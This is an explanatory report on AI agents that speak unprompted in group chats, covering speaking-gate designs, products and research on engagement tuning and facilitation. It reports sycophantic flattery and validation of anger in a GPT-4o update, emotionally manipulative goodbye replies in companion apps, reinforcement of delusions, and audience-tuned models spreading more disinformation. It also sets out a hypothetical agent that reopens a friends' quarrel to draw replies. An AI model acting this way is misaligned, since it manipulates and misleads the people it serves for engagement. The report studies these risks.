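# Risks of AI Agents That Speak Unprompted in Human Group Conversations

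## What it means for an AI to speak unprompted in a group chat

An unprompted agent, also called a proactive agent, is an AI that can message a group without anyone asking or tagging it. More familiar chatbots are reactive agents, which answer only when someone addresses them. Companies now offer unprompted agents for workplace channels and for the chats of friends and families. By choosing when to speak, an unprompted agent can shift what a group pays attention to, how its members behave and what they decide. The company that runs the agent may also gain from shifting them in a particular direction.

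Anthropic's product Claude Tag puts its AI model, Claude, into channels of Slack, a workplace chat program, alongside the human members. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) gives an example in which two engineers, Priya and Devon, are working on the same software bug. Priya has a theory and Devon has the evidence for it, but neither has a free hour to investigate. Their messages aren't addressed to Claude and don't ask for anything. Two minutes later, Claude opens a thread with an investigation already running and brings both engineers into it.

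This example comes from a vendor, so it naturally shows a welcome intervention. Even so, Priya and Devon now have a thread to read that neither of them started, and software has picked the next item of work in front of the whole channel.

Everyone in that channel can see that Claude is an AI. A hidden agent is an AI participant that the other members haven't been told is an AI. It might use a human name and a photograph. Either kind of agent, labelled or hidden, can speak unprompted or wait for a question. Social media researchers use the older and broader term social bot for any automated account that posts or replies on a platform, labelled or not.

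### How an agent decides to speak

An unprompted agent runs a loop that usually restarts with each new message. The agent reads the recent history, works out what it could contribute, and decides whether to post it or stay silent. The part that makes this decision is the speaking gate. A reactive agent has a trivial gate, which opens when someone types the agent's name.

*GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop in full. When a message arrives, the system turns any picture, video or voice note into text and adds the result to a short window of recent messages. A small language model reads that window and picks one of six actions: stay silent, give emotional support, offer a suggestion, correct a fact, add background knowledge, or "style balancing", which means adjusting the tone of the conversation or calming a quarrel. Meanwhile, a second small model strips personal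 details from the new message. Unless the first model picks silence, a large model then writes a reply, using the cleaned history, the chosen action and a count of how often each member has been posting. The reply joins the conversation and becomes part of what the agent reads on the next round.

GroupGPT runs its gate before drafting a remark, mainly to reduce cost. A cheap model filters out most messages, so the expensive model never has to process them. In other designs, the agent first writes a few candidate remarks privately, and the gate then scores them. Drafting first allows the gate to assess whether a particular remark is worth everyone's time, rather than only whether the moment suits some kind of remark.

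The gate's decisions also depend on how much of the conversation it reads. Claude Tag's original gate was a lightweight classifier that looked at each message on its own and decided yes or no. It did not respond to Priya or Devon, which Anthropic considers the correct result for each message read alone. Anthropic removed the classifier in August 2026. Claude now reads across the channel, along with its memory and any standing instructions. It then replies inline, starts deeper work in a thread, passes the message to work already under way, or says nothing. Anthropic grades these choices against a rubric that includes how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person is better placed to respond. The company reports an improvement of roughly 30% but does not explain how it measured this.

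Vendors at least say that agents should show restraint. Anthropic says in its post that an annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one, and when Claude keeps finding nothing to add in a channel, it stops following the channel until someone tags it. Microsoft similarly advises developers who build agents for its Teams chat software that the best agents will know when and how to respond, and won't be the ones that respond most.

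Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProACT*, give the decision a formal shape. Write Hₜ for the conversation up to turn t, stored as a list of messages with a speaker attached to each. At every turn the agent chooses an action

aₜ ∈ {∅, uₜ}

where ∅ is silence and uₜ is a message that the whole group can see. Silence counts as an action here, so an evaluator can mark it right or wrong just like a message. Speaking is appropriate only if the conversation contains evidence of a "collaboration breakdown" that warrants stepping in, the message fits that breakdown, and it is likely to help without disrupting useful discussion.

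The list of breakdowns has eight entries:

- conflict
- uncertainty
- an underspecified plan
- a forgotten constraint
- drift away from the goal
- a discussion that loops
- participation imbalance, where one perspective dominates or an important voice is missing
- a commitment that the group is about to make before it has dealt with the risks

ProACT's agent first diagnoses which of these breakdowns is present, if any, and whether it calls for a message. If it does, the agent follows a short written procedure for that kind of breakdown, such as asking a clarifying question or reminding the group of an earlier constraint. Disagreement counts as a breakdown only when it blocks the work, for example by hiding a trade-off.

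That leaves open how sure the agent should be before it speaks. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, had proposed an answer in 1999 in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His test case was LookOut, a program that read a person's email and had to judge whether to step in and help schedule a meeting. Horvitz's rule is to act when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. In simplified form, let p be the probability that the user wants the help, b the benefit of help that the user wants, and c the cost of help that the user does not want. Acting beats doing nothing when

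p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c).

Suppose a needed answer gives the user 4 units of benefit and an unneeded one does 1 unit of harm. The program should speak whenever it estimates a more than 20% chance that the answer is needed. Such a low threshold makes sense when a good answer saves the user an hour and a bad one takes only a moment to read.

### What changes in a group

Horvitz wrote about one person at a desk, but a message in a group reaches everyone. With the same made-up numbers, in a channel of ten people where only one might need the answer, an unneeded message loses 10 units in total, so the threshold for speaking rises from 20% to 10/14, or about 71%. Even that threshold is too low, because it ignores the time the other nine readers lose when the answer is useful. If they lose 1 unit each in that case too, a perfect answer gains 4 units for one person and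 loses 9 for the rest, so the agent should never post it in the main channel, however sure it is. If all ten people need the answer, the threshold drops back to 20%. A gate for a group therefore has to estimate how many people a message would help as well as whether it would help. Moving the reply into a side thread reduces the loss.

Someone also has to decide whose benefit counts. An operator trying to increase engagement could count replies, time spent or return visits as the benefit, and the same rule would then make the agent speak more often.

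When an agent serves one user, that user's wishes settle most disputes about what it should do. Yang and colleagues argue that group agents need their own formulation because a group has no such person, and its members may have different, uncertain or conflicting intents, as well as different knowledge and authority. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes one such agent, a single Claude per channel that interacts with everyone. Administrators choose its tools and channels and set spending limits. Members can steer its behaviour in plain language, and any one of them can switch off its automatic responses, so one person can end unprompted replies for the whole channel, including for colleagues who liked them.

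Members of a group also watch each other react. A person alone with a chatbot can ignore a poor suggestion without anyone knowing. In a group, when the first person answers "good idea", the others notice that reaction as well as the suggestion.

An agent could steer a group's norms, its attention or its decisions, such as which restaurant to book or which design to ship. Norms are shared, mostly unwritten expectations about how members talk and act. If an agent answers every half-formed theory with an instant investigation, people may start to post more of them, or stop posting them. Attention is what the group is looking at and whom it is listening to, and Claude's thread moved two engineers' attention to one bug. Designers already build for all three. GroupGPT balances style to influence norms, while ProACT responds to participation imbalance by redirecting attention and to risky commitments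 by trying to change or delay a decision.

An agent can influence a group's decision without favouring one side. Groups that already lean one way tend to lean further that way after discussion, which psychologists call group polarization. An agent could strengthen or weaken this tendency by changing which arguments people hear.

In 1955 the social psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two ways other people change what someone says or does. Informational influence means changing one's view because others' statements seem to be evidence. For example, Priya might drop her theory because Claude reports that the server logs contradict it, which is good if the report is accurate. Normative influence means going along with others to be accepted or to avoid friction, as when an agent posts "Sounds like everyone is happy with Friday" and the one member who wanted Thursday doesn't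 object.

The pressure on the member who wanted Thursday comes from the other people, whom the agent's message has made to look united. The member can feel this pressure without caring about the agent's approval. An agent with no social standing might therefore exert normative influence simply by summarising. The summary might also be wrong, and the member who wanted Thursday is the person least likely to point that out.

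### Products in late 2026

Vendors use "proactive" loosely. It can mean that an agent speaks to a group unasked, messages its owner unasked, or works in the background without saying anything.

Claude Tag is the clearest documented case of an agent that speaks to a group. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 as a beta for business customers on Slack. At launch, Claude took the initiative only if someone had enabled "ambient" behaviour, which lets it flag information from other channels and follow up on threads that have gone quiet. The August update describes unprompted replies as a normal part of the product, with a switch to turn them off.

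Wabi, a messaging app in which each group shares one AI assistant, brings the same idea to private life. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, opened Wabi to the public on October 19, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*. The assistant can plan a trip or make a calendar inside the chat. DoNews' *AI进不了相亲相爱一家人，怎么办？* (2026), a Chinese column on AI in family chats, describes it as a permanent member that needs no tagging. When the family talks about where to eat at the weekend, a restaurant poll appears in the chat. Such a poll influences the decision more than it appears to, since whoever writes the options has already narrowed the choice. DoNews reports that in late October Wabi announced a $50 million funding round at a valuation of $1.25 billion. EconoTimes reported that the service was free and the company had not settled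 on a business model, so it is too early to know how much revenue the company will need from the assistant, or how it will raise it.

Kylon, a competitor, writes that the workplace messaging platform Ando is designed around agents that join conversations when they have something useful to add, without waiting for a mention. Customers can bring agents from several companies into the same channels. It is unclear how often those agents speak without being mentioned.

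OpenAI's dots take plenty of initiative, but each directs it at one person, its owner. *Introducing dots*, from September 2026, describes them as always-on agents that can work on their own. By December 2, OpenAI was offering them worldwide on its Plus, Pro and Business plans, and in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* it promises help before the user asks. A dot can text first, but according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, it can text only its owner, and only the owner can text it. Sood (2026) reports in *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* that owners can also reach their dots through Slack and Microsoft Teams. Being reachable there doesn't mean that dots speak unasked in shared channels, and unless they start to, they belong with personal assistants. They can still affect groups indirectly. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot spots a scheduling conflict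 at a volunteer event and helps its owner rearrange the shifts.

Slackbot, the assistant built into Slack, mostly waits for prompts. The Letter Two's *Slackbot Steps Into the AI Spotlight* (2026) calls it a proactive agent, but Slack's user guide explains how to send it prompts and get responses. When it does take initiative, it does so silently. *Meet the new Slack*, from Slack's parent company Salesforce, describes Slackbot reading channels and updating customer records on its own. These actions don't give anyone an unwanted message to read, although a wrong entry in a sales record could mislead people later.

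OpenAI has retired ChatGPT's group chats. It began piloting them in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on November 13, 2025, and began extending them worldwide a week later. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) said that ChatGPT would follow the conversation and decide when to respond and when to stay quiet. In practice, it seems to have been closer to a reactive agent. TechRadar's reviewer found in *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally* that it would not enter an argument about dinner unless someone brought it in. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) noted at the launch that most users still preferred talking to AI one-on-one. From July 9, 2026, nobody could create or join a group chat. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives simplicity as the reason and promises more work on collaboration. The closure is weak evidence about unprompted speech,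 since the product did so little of it.

Outside these products, practice varies even within one company. Tencent's QQ messaging app has group bots that can post unasked, DoNews reports, while users of its much larger app WeChat cannot add the official assistant to a group and have to open it from a menu. People can also install an agent themselves. Shen and colleagues point out that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, works in group chats on WhatsApp and Telegram. The operator may then be a member of the group, and the agent need not follow any vendor's rubric.

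### Four views of the risk

People who study or build these systems disagree about what the risks are and how serious they are. Some expect operators that profit from heavier use to tune unprompted agents for engagement at the group's expense. Others think a well-timed AI can help people talk to each other by drawing out quiet members and getting stuck discussions moving, and that keeping it silent would lose these benefits. Still others worry most about hidden agents, especially when someone runs many of them together to create manufactured consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement. Sceptics reply that bots have so far influenced people much less than the warnings implied, and they see little reason to expect more from an AI in a group chat.

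## The case that unprompted agents will serve engagement

The engagement argument concerns an operator that counts use as the benefit in Horvitz's rule. It has three premises:

1. Operators earn more when people use their products more.
2. Operators can tune an agent's speaking gate, and its choice of message, on replies and return visits, and they will.
3. The messages that draw the most replies are not always the ones that help the group.

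If all three hold, the agent will come to speak more often and more provocatively than the group would like.

An agent can come to serve engagement without anyone intending it. An engineer compares two versions, sees that one gets more replies, and ships it. The engineer might never read the messages that drew the extra replies, and next month's comparison starts from the version that shipped.

### A worked example

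The numbers in this example are invented. Six friends are planning a weekend on an island, and their chat includes an unprompted agent. Last year two of them, Sam and Lena, fell out over how to split a bill. The agent has drafted three messages and can also stay silent.

| Option | Expected replies | Value to the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful fact: "The last ferry back on Sunday is at 4, not 6." | 1 | +5 |
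| Teasing question: "So who's going to miss the ferry this time?" | 4 | +1 |
| Jab: "Are we splitting the bill Sam's way or Lena's way this year?" | 7 | −4 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises value to the group posts the ferry time, while one that maximises replies asks about the bill. The question about the bill gets more replies because it reopens a discussion. The ferry time settles something, so one person writes "thanks" and the friends move on.

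Counting replies also changes when the agent speaks. If the jab were the only draft available, an agent serving the group would stay silent. But if only replies count, silence never scores higher than speaking, because no message can get fewer than zero replies. The agent will have no reason to stay silent until the operator adds a penalty, such as one for each message or for each member who mutes the chat.

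In practice the shift would probably be gradual. Suppose the agent starts by posting the three kinds of message equally often. At each update, the operator scales each kind's share in proportion to the replies it draws. If sᵢ is the current share of one kind and rᵢ is its expected number of replies, the new share is

sᵢ′ = sᵢrᵢ / (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃)

| | Useful facts | Teasing questions | Jabs | Replies per message | Value per message |
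| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.0 | +0.7 |
| After 1 update | 8% | 33% | 58% | 5.5 | −1.6 |
| After 2 updates | 2% | 24% | 74% | 6.2 | −2.7 |
| After 3 updates | under 1% | 16% | 84% | 6.5 | −3.2 |

The operator sees replies per message rise by more than 60%, but nobody measures what is in the last column. The operator also never wrote an instruction about old quarrels.

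The conversation changes along with the agent. Jabs account for 58% of the replies to the agent at the start and 90% after three updates. The agent reads those replies before its next turn, so it drafts later messages from a more quarrelsome history. The friends adapt too. If the liveliest exchanges are the needling ones, needling becomes a normal way to talk in the chat, and the others may not notice when someone looks up the ferry time.

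The example assumes that reply counts stay fixed, which favors the argument. Real friends would get bored of discussing the bill. The agent might then find another sore point or run out of them.

### Tuning a chatbot on replies

A companion app has already used a selector much like the one in the example, though in one-to-one chats. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built at Chai Research, whose users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers labelled past chatbot messages by what the user did next, in the simplest version by whether the user replied at all. They trained a small model to predict that label, had the chatbot write several candidate messages each time (four in one set of tests), and sent the one that scored highest. In live tests, average conversation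 length rose by up to 70%, and retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30%.

The underlying chatbot stayed the same, so the gain came from choosing among its messages. Some group agents already draft several remarks and score them, and an operator could substitute a score like this one without much engineering. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and return. That is reasonable for entertainment, but a group planning a trip may talk for longer only because the planning is going badly.

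Tuning on user reactions doesn't always produce a chattier agent, however. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Meta's assistant, placing no weight, some weight and more weight on a prediction of whether a user would put a heart on a message. They tested each version on real users, with at least a million prompts each. The version with the most weight earned 28% more hearts than the version with none, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

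The model learned to close conversations because people tend to put a heart on the message that ends a pleasant one. A group agent tuned on hearts might therefore interrupt less than one tuned on replies. This result doesn't contradict the premise about tuning, but the prediction that agents will speak more often holds only for some metrics. Han and colleagues list next-day return as another signal an operator could use, but warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. That difficulty gives operators a practical reason to prefer quick signals, including replies.

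### What attention rewards do to content

Twitter is a good test of how content changes when software selects it for reactions. Its main feed ranked tweets by predicting how likely the user was to reply, repost, linger and so on. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that recruited 806 users in February 2023. The study collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in shuffled order. The recent tweets reflect the user's own choice of whom to follow, so comparing the two sets shows what the ranking adds.

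The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, or nearly half the usual spread between tweets. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets also showed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about the other political side after reading the ranked tweets than after reading the recent ones, by 0.17 standard deviations.

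People rated the political tweets ranked for engagement as less wanted than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Across all topics, though, they rated the ranked tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the same holds for group agents, an agent tuned to get replies might be harmless when friends are choosing a film but bad for them when the group is already divided.

Milli and colleagues captured each person's feed once per round of the study, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also note that the effects may not last. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on users' feelings about the two political sides over periods of up to three months.

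Twitter's ranking could only choose among existing tweets, but a language model can write new messages designed to win engagement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over audiences in three tasks: selling products, campaigning for office and posting about the news. A model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, commented on the versions and picked their favourite. The researchers trained the model to write more like the winners and, in one variant, to predict the audience's comments as well.

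That variant gave the clearest result on social media posts. The trained Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, despite instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% increase, but it amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Some distortions were small. For example, the trained model wrote that 80 people had died in a bombing when the article it was given reported at least 78 deaths.

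Training models to win an audience increased harmful content in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm that the researchers examined, though sometimes by very little. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% even though the posts became more popular.

The main weakness of this experiment is its audience. El and Zou tested the appeal of the trained models' writing on real people only for the sales task, where participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The social media task is closer to a group chat, but its evidence of popularity comes entirely from simulated readers, who judged single posts with no shared history and no friends present.

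An unprompted agent chooses when to speak, and companion apps show how much timing can matter. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the user in 1,200 short chats on six popular apps and end each one by saying goodbye. The researchers class 37% of the apps' replies to the goodbye as emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that the app still had something to tell them. In controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, replies of this kind increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

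Longer use plainly didn't benefit the user here, because they had already said that they wanted to leave. The equivalent in a group is an agent posting one more question after a thread has run its course. The audit can't establish whether a developer wrote the tactics deliberately or a model picked them up in training.

*Delusional spirals* are long conversations in which a chatbot reinforces a user's false beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. This correlation doesn't show that romantic messages prolong conversations, because people already attached to a chatbot probably both flirt more and stay longer.

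### The flattery episode of April 2025

OpenAI has reported that using user feedback as a training signal helped change a model in a way the company did not want. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update fully four days later.

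One of the update's several changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals that rewarded the model in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Before the launch, the company ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with the old one. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery to check this. It went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the flattery resulted from too much focus on short-term feedback and commits the company to giving long-term satisfaction more weight.

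A thumbs-up measures approval rather than use, so on this account the update wasn't tuned purely for engagement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that gives engagement a larger role. The Times reported that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success, and that the flattering version won its test because users came back more often. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure.

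The episode is good evidence that a company can end up with a model it didn't intend by following a metric its users generated. It is also evidence that companies can correct such mistakes quickly, at least when the behaviour is blatant and hundreds of millions of people use the product. An agent that mentions an old quarrel slightly too often would be harder to catch, because each group sees only its own chat and its members might blame Sam. An agent rewarded for approval might also learn to side with the majority of a group.

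### Meta's chatbots that write first

Meta has the best-documented plan to retain users by having chatbots speak first. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm that was helping Meta train customisable chatbots under the name Project Omni. The chatbots would draw on earlier conversations to message people unprompted. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the guidelines said that the project would provide value for users and "ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention." In a sample message, a film-themed bot says it hopes the user is having "a harmonious day", asks about new favourite soundtracks and offers suggestions for the next movie night.

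Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature. A spokesperson told Business Insider that a bot would follow up only if the user had started the conversation, and would not write again if the user ignored its first follow-up. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) adds that the user must have sent at least five messages in the previous 14 days. The bots also had to stay positive and avoid controversial subjects unless the user had raised them.

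These limits are sensible for a private chat but would be much weaker in a group. Suppose each person ignores a given follow-up 80% of the time (another invented number). In a private chat, the rule about ignored messages would then stop the bot 80% of the time. In a group of ten people who decide independently, all ten would ignore the message only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Someone would answer the other 89% of the time, and the bot could take that as permission from everyone. The rule about controversial subjects has a similar weakness, since Sam or Lena has probably mentioned the bill at some point.

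Meta's financial interest in conversation has grown since then. *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that Meta planned to use people's chats with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads and recommendations they see elsewhere on its apps, starting December 16, 2025. People could opt out only by not using the assistant. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said that the assistant would eventually earn money through ads or subscriptions. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Roytburg that the change probably adds to Meta's incentive to keep people chatting. Meta replied that its AI work was focused on "building a great consumer experience" and that no ads would appear inside the chats. Keeping ads out of the chats doesn't remove the incentive, because a longer chat still gives Meta more information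 for targeting ads elsewhere.

So the premise that operators earn from use is well supported for Meta, and Project Omni shows that the company wanted unprompted messages to increase use. But none of this reporting describes an unprompted agent in a group.

Evidence about group products from 2026 is limited and hard to interpret. In September, The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) reported complaints on Reddit that tagging Meta AI in WhatsApp groups had stopped working. WhatsApp had not confirmed any change. If Meta removed the feature, it gave up an easy way to increase use, but a fault could equally explain the complaints.

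Researchers have been building group agents with aims other than engagement. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice agent that speaks only when a group misses or misstates a fact in a shared document, and only after giving people a chance to correct the mistake themselves. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) scores models on how well their timing matches people's judgments of when to contribute. An agent can therefore speak unprompted without being designed to get replies, although neither of these projects depends on users for revenue.

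### Replies to the argument

Subscription products may do better if their agents are brief. An employer that pays for an agent wants finished work, and unneeded messages waste staff time. With a flat fee, each extra message also costs the operator money and earns nothing. This is a good reason to worry less about workplace agents than about free ones for friends and families. But De Freitas and colleagues point out that companion apps that sell subscriptions also profit from longer engagement. And an operator that charges by usage earns money even from an investigation that nobody asked for.

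Annoyed groups can also remove the agent. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that Meta's unsolicited messages risked seeming annoying and intrusive. De Freitas and colleagues found that the farewell tactics that kept people talking also made them more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. This gives operators a long-term reason to avoid such tactics, but an operator that chooses its next version from a week of data will see the extra replies and miss most of the departures.

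Even a far-sighted operator might not give the group what it needs. In the example of the six friends, suppose the operator expects 200 more replies if the agent stays, and each jab carries a 2% risk that the friends remove it. That risk lowers the jab's score by 4 expected replies, from 7 to 3, so the teasing question now scores highest with 4. The ferry time still comes last with 1. The risk of removal stops the agent from picking fights, but the agent makes small talk instead of giving the ferry time. For the ferry time to score highest, the risk of removal would have to exceed 3% for the jab and 1.5% for the teasing question.

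That threat depends on how easily the product lets people remove the agent. Any member of a Slack channel can switch off Claude's unprompted replies. Where removal takes an administrator or an awkward discussion, an annoyed member may just mute the chat, and the agent will keep talking to those who still answer it.

The most serious objection is that no public study appears to have tested an engagement-tuned agent in a real group chat. Chai's users talked to a chatbot alone, Twitter's ranking sorted posts for one reader at a time, and El and Zou's audience was simulated. People who know each other might behave quite differently. They can tell the agent to stop talking or make a running joke of it. They might also be easier to provoke, since two years of their messages can be used to identify the subjects that upset them.

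The weakest premise is that operators will tune group agents to get more replies and return visits. Chai showed that this tuning is feasible, and there is enough evidence to support the premise that popular messages are not always good ones. But no operator of a group agent has said publicly that it tunes for engagement, and Anthropic's rubric for Claude in Slack includes usefulness. These facts are somewhat reassuring, though a company can grade individual messages on usefulness and still choose between versions of the agent based on usage, so a published rubric doesn't rule out tuning for engagement.

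An experiment could at least show how much the choice of metric matters. Researchers could put the same agent into a few hundred consenting groups, train its gate on replies in half of them and on ratings members give a day later in the other half, and compare what it posts in each half after a month.

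## The case for an AI that helps groups talk

Researchers who build agents to help group discussions argue that groups often talk badly on their own. One or two people dominate, facts that only one member knows never come up, and the group settles on an early favourite before anyone has examined the alternatives. These researchers think an agent that speaks unprompted can fix these problems. An agent that waits to be asked mostly can't, because the members don't notice the problems and so never ask for help.

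### Facts that only one person knows

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied what researchers now call a hidden profile, a choice in which a group's combined information favours one option while each member's own information favours another. Suppose three of the friends planning the island weekend are choosing between two houses, and every good point counts equally.

| | Harbour house | Hill house |
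| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam knows | near the ferry | sea view, big kitchen |
| Lena knows | a bed for everyone | sea view, big kitchen |
| Tom knows | allows dogs | sea view, big kitchen |
| Together they know | 3 good points | 2 good points |

Each of the three friends sees one point in favour of the harbour house and two in favour of the hill house, so they all want the hill house before they start chatting. If they pooled what they know, they would choose the harbour house.

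Discussion may not fix this, because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up than one that only one friend knows. Suppose each friend mentions a fact they know with a probability of 40%. Someone will then mention the sea view 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), but the dogs will come up only 40% of the time. All three points about the harbour house will come up just 6% of the time (0.4³). An agent that asks each friend what else they know might raise that probability from 40% to 70%. The full case for the harbour house would then come up 34% of the time, a big improvement, though the friends would still usually miss it.

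To its members, this discussion seems to be going well because everyone agrees. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 online groups of five a harder problem of the same kind. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each good fact about a city counted for one point and each bad fact for minus one. The best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, but every member's own briefing favoured the runner-up. Only about a quarter of the groups chose the best city. Even so, members reported high success and productivity, and more than three quarters said they would rather repeat the task with the same group than with a new one, so these groups had little reason to ask anyone for help.

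### Drawing out quiet members

Early facilitation agents followed simple rules. *Bot in the Bunch* (Kim, Eun and colleagues, 2020) describes GroupfeedBot, a Telegram chatbot that set time limits, asked silent members for their opinions by name, asked whoever had written the fewest words to say more, and posted summaries. The researchers compared one group of ten people using GroupfeedBot with another group of ten using a basic chatbot. People participated more evenly with GroupfeedBot, especially in open debate, but the group's answers were no better. With only one group per chatbot, a single talkative person could account for the difference in participation.

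The participants in the small groups were strangers. The researchers thought the bot could more easily nudge a new group, whose norms are still flexible. That makes sense for a first test, but it also suggests that an agent present from a group's first day could have unusual influence over how its members learn to talk.

A year later, the same team tested a second chatbot, DebateBot, on 64 people in 12 groups discussing ethical dilemmas, such as whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash (Kim, Eun and colleagues, 2021, *Moderator Chatbot for Deliberative Discussion*). In some groups the bot took members through fixed stages, starting with time to form an opinion alone, and in some it called on quiet members. The fixed stages produced a wider range of opinions. Calling on quiet members made participation more even but didn't increase it overall. It also brought the group's conclusion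 closer to what members privately thought, which suggests that fewer people were going along with an answer they didn't believe. The researchers caution that the bot may not suit divisive subjects such as race, religion and politics.

How an agent approaches a quiet person makes a difference too. Do, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, gave 42 groups of three to six strangers half an hour to write a slogan for a bake sale. Every six minutes, a bot identified the member who had contributed least. It then used one of five approaches:

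- naming that person in front of everyone
- naming them in a private message
- asking everyone in public to contribute
- sending the same general request privately
- privately asking the most talkative member to bring the quiet one in

A sixth set of groups got only a general remark that balanced participation is important.

The researchers measured balance with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does nearly everything. It was 0.11 when the bot named people privately and 0.10 when it publicly asked everyone, both significantly lower than the 0.15 in groups that got the general remark. It was 0.19 when the bot named people publicly. Of the roughly 30 people in those groups, 20 mentioned embarrassment or withdrawal as a drawback. Some seem to have answered the bot and then withdrawn from the discussion. None of the approaches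 improved the slogans.

When the bot asked a talkative member to help, participation was no better balanced than when it named the quiet person in public, but people found the request less intrusive and less embarrassing. It may also have made them more willing to draw quiet people into a discussion themselves. Do and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to do this before and after the study. The average answer rose by 0.24 points where the bot worked through another member and fell by 0.47 where it named people publicly. The difference was only marginally significant, with seven groups per approach. If the difference is real, a bot that takes over the job of including people can leave group members less willing to do it, even while the participation figures improve.

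Newer agents can check whether their help is working. *ChatMuse* (2026) describes an agent that supports small groups talking in person through mixed reality, which overlays digital content on the room. One version of the agent assessed whether its earlier support had been useful, unlike a simpler version. Averaged over six groups, participation inequality was about 17% in the baseline condition, 18% with the simpler version and 6% with the version that assessed its support. Only the latter made participation more equal on average, though six groups is a very small sample.

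### Whether decisions improve

More even participation does little good if the group still makes the wrong choice. Alsobay and colleagues had groups choose a city with either no help, a one-time reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or a facilitator run by GPT-4o. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Neither the human nor the AI facilitators knew anything about the cities.

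On average, groups with the AI brought up 2.9 more of the 30 possible facts than groups with no help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of the groups with no help. Yet only 23% of the groups with the AI chose the best city, compared with 31% of those with no help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human facilitators, who were ordinary participants rather than professionals, didn't significantly improve decisions either.

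In 63% of the groups with the AI, the facts raised in discussion favoured the best city, but many of these groups still chose another. Across the experiment, choices depended more on facts about the city that members had preferred at the start. An agent that only collects facts can't do much to change how members weigh them.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. In two thirds of the groups, after new messages, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, and playing devil's advocate (arguing against an emerging agreement to test it). It intervened only if the top score exceeded 70. If someone posted while it was preparing a message, it dropped the message and started again.

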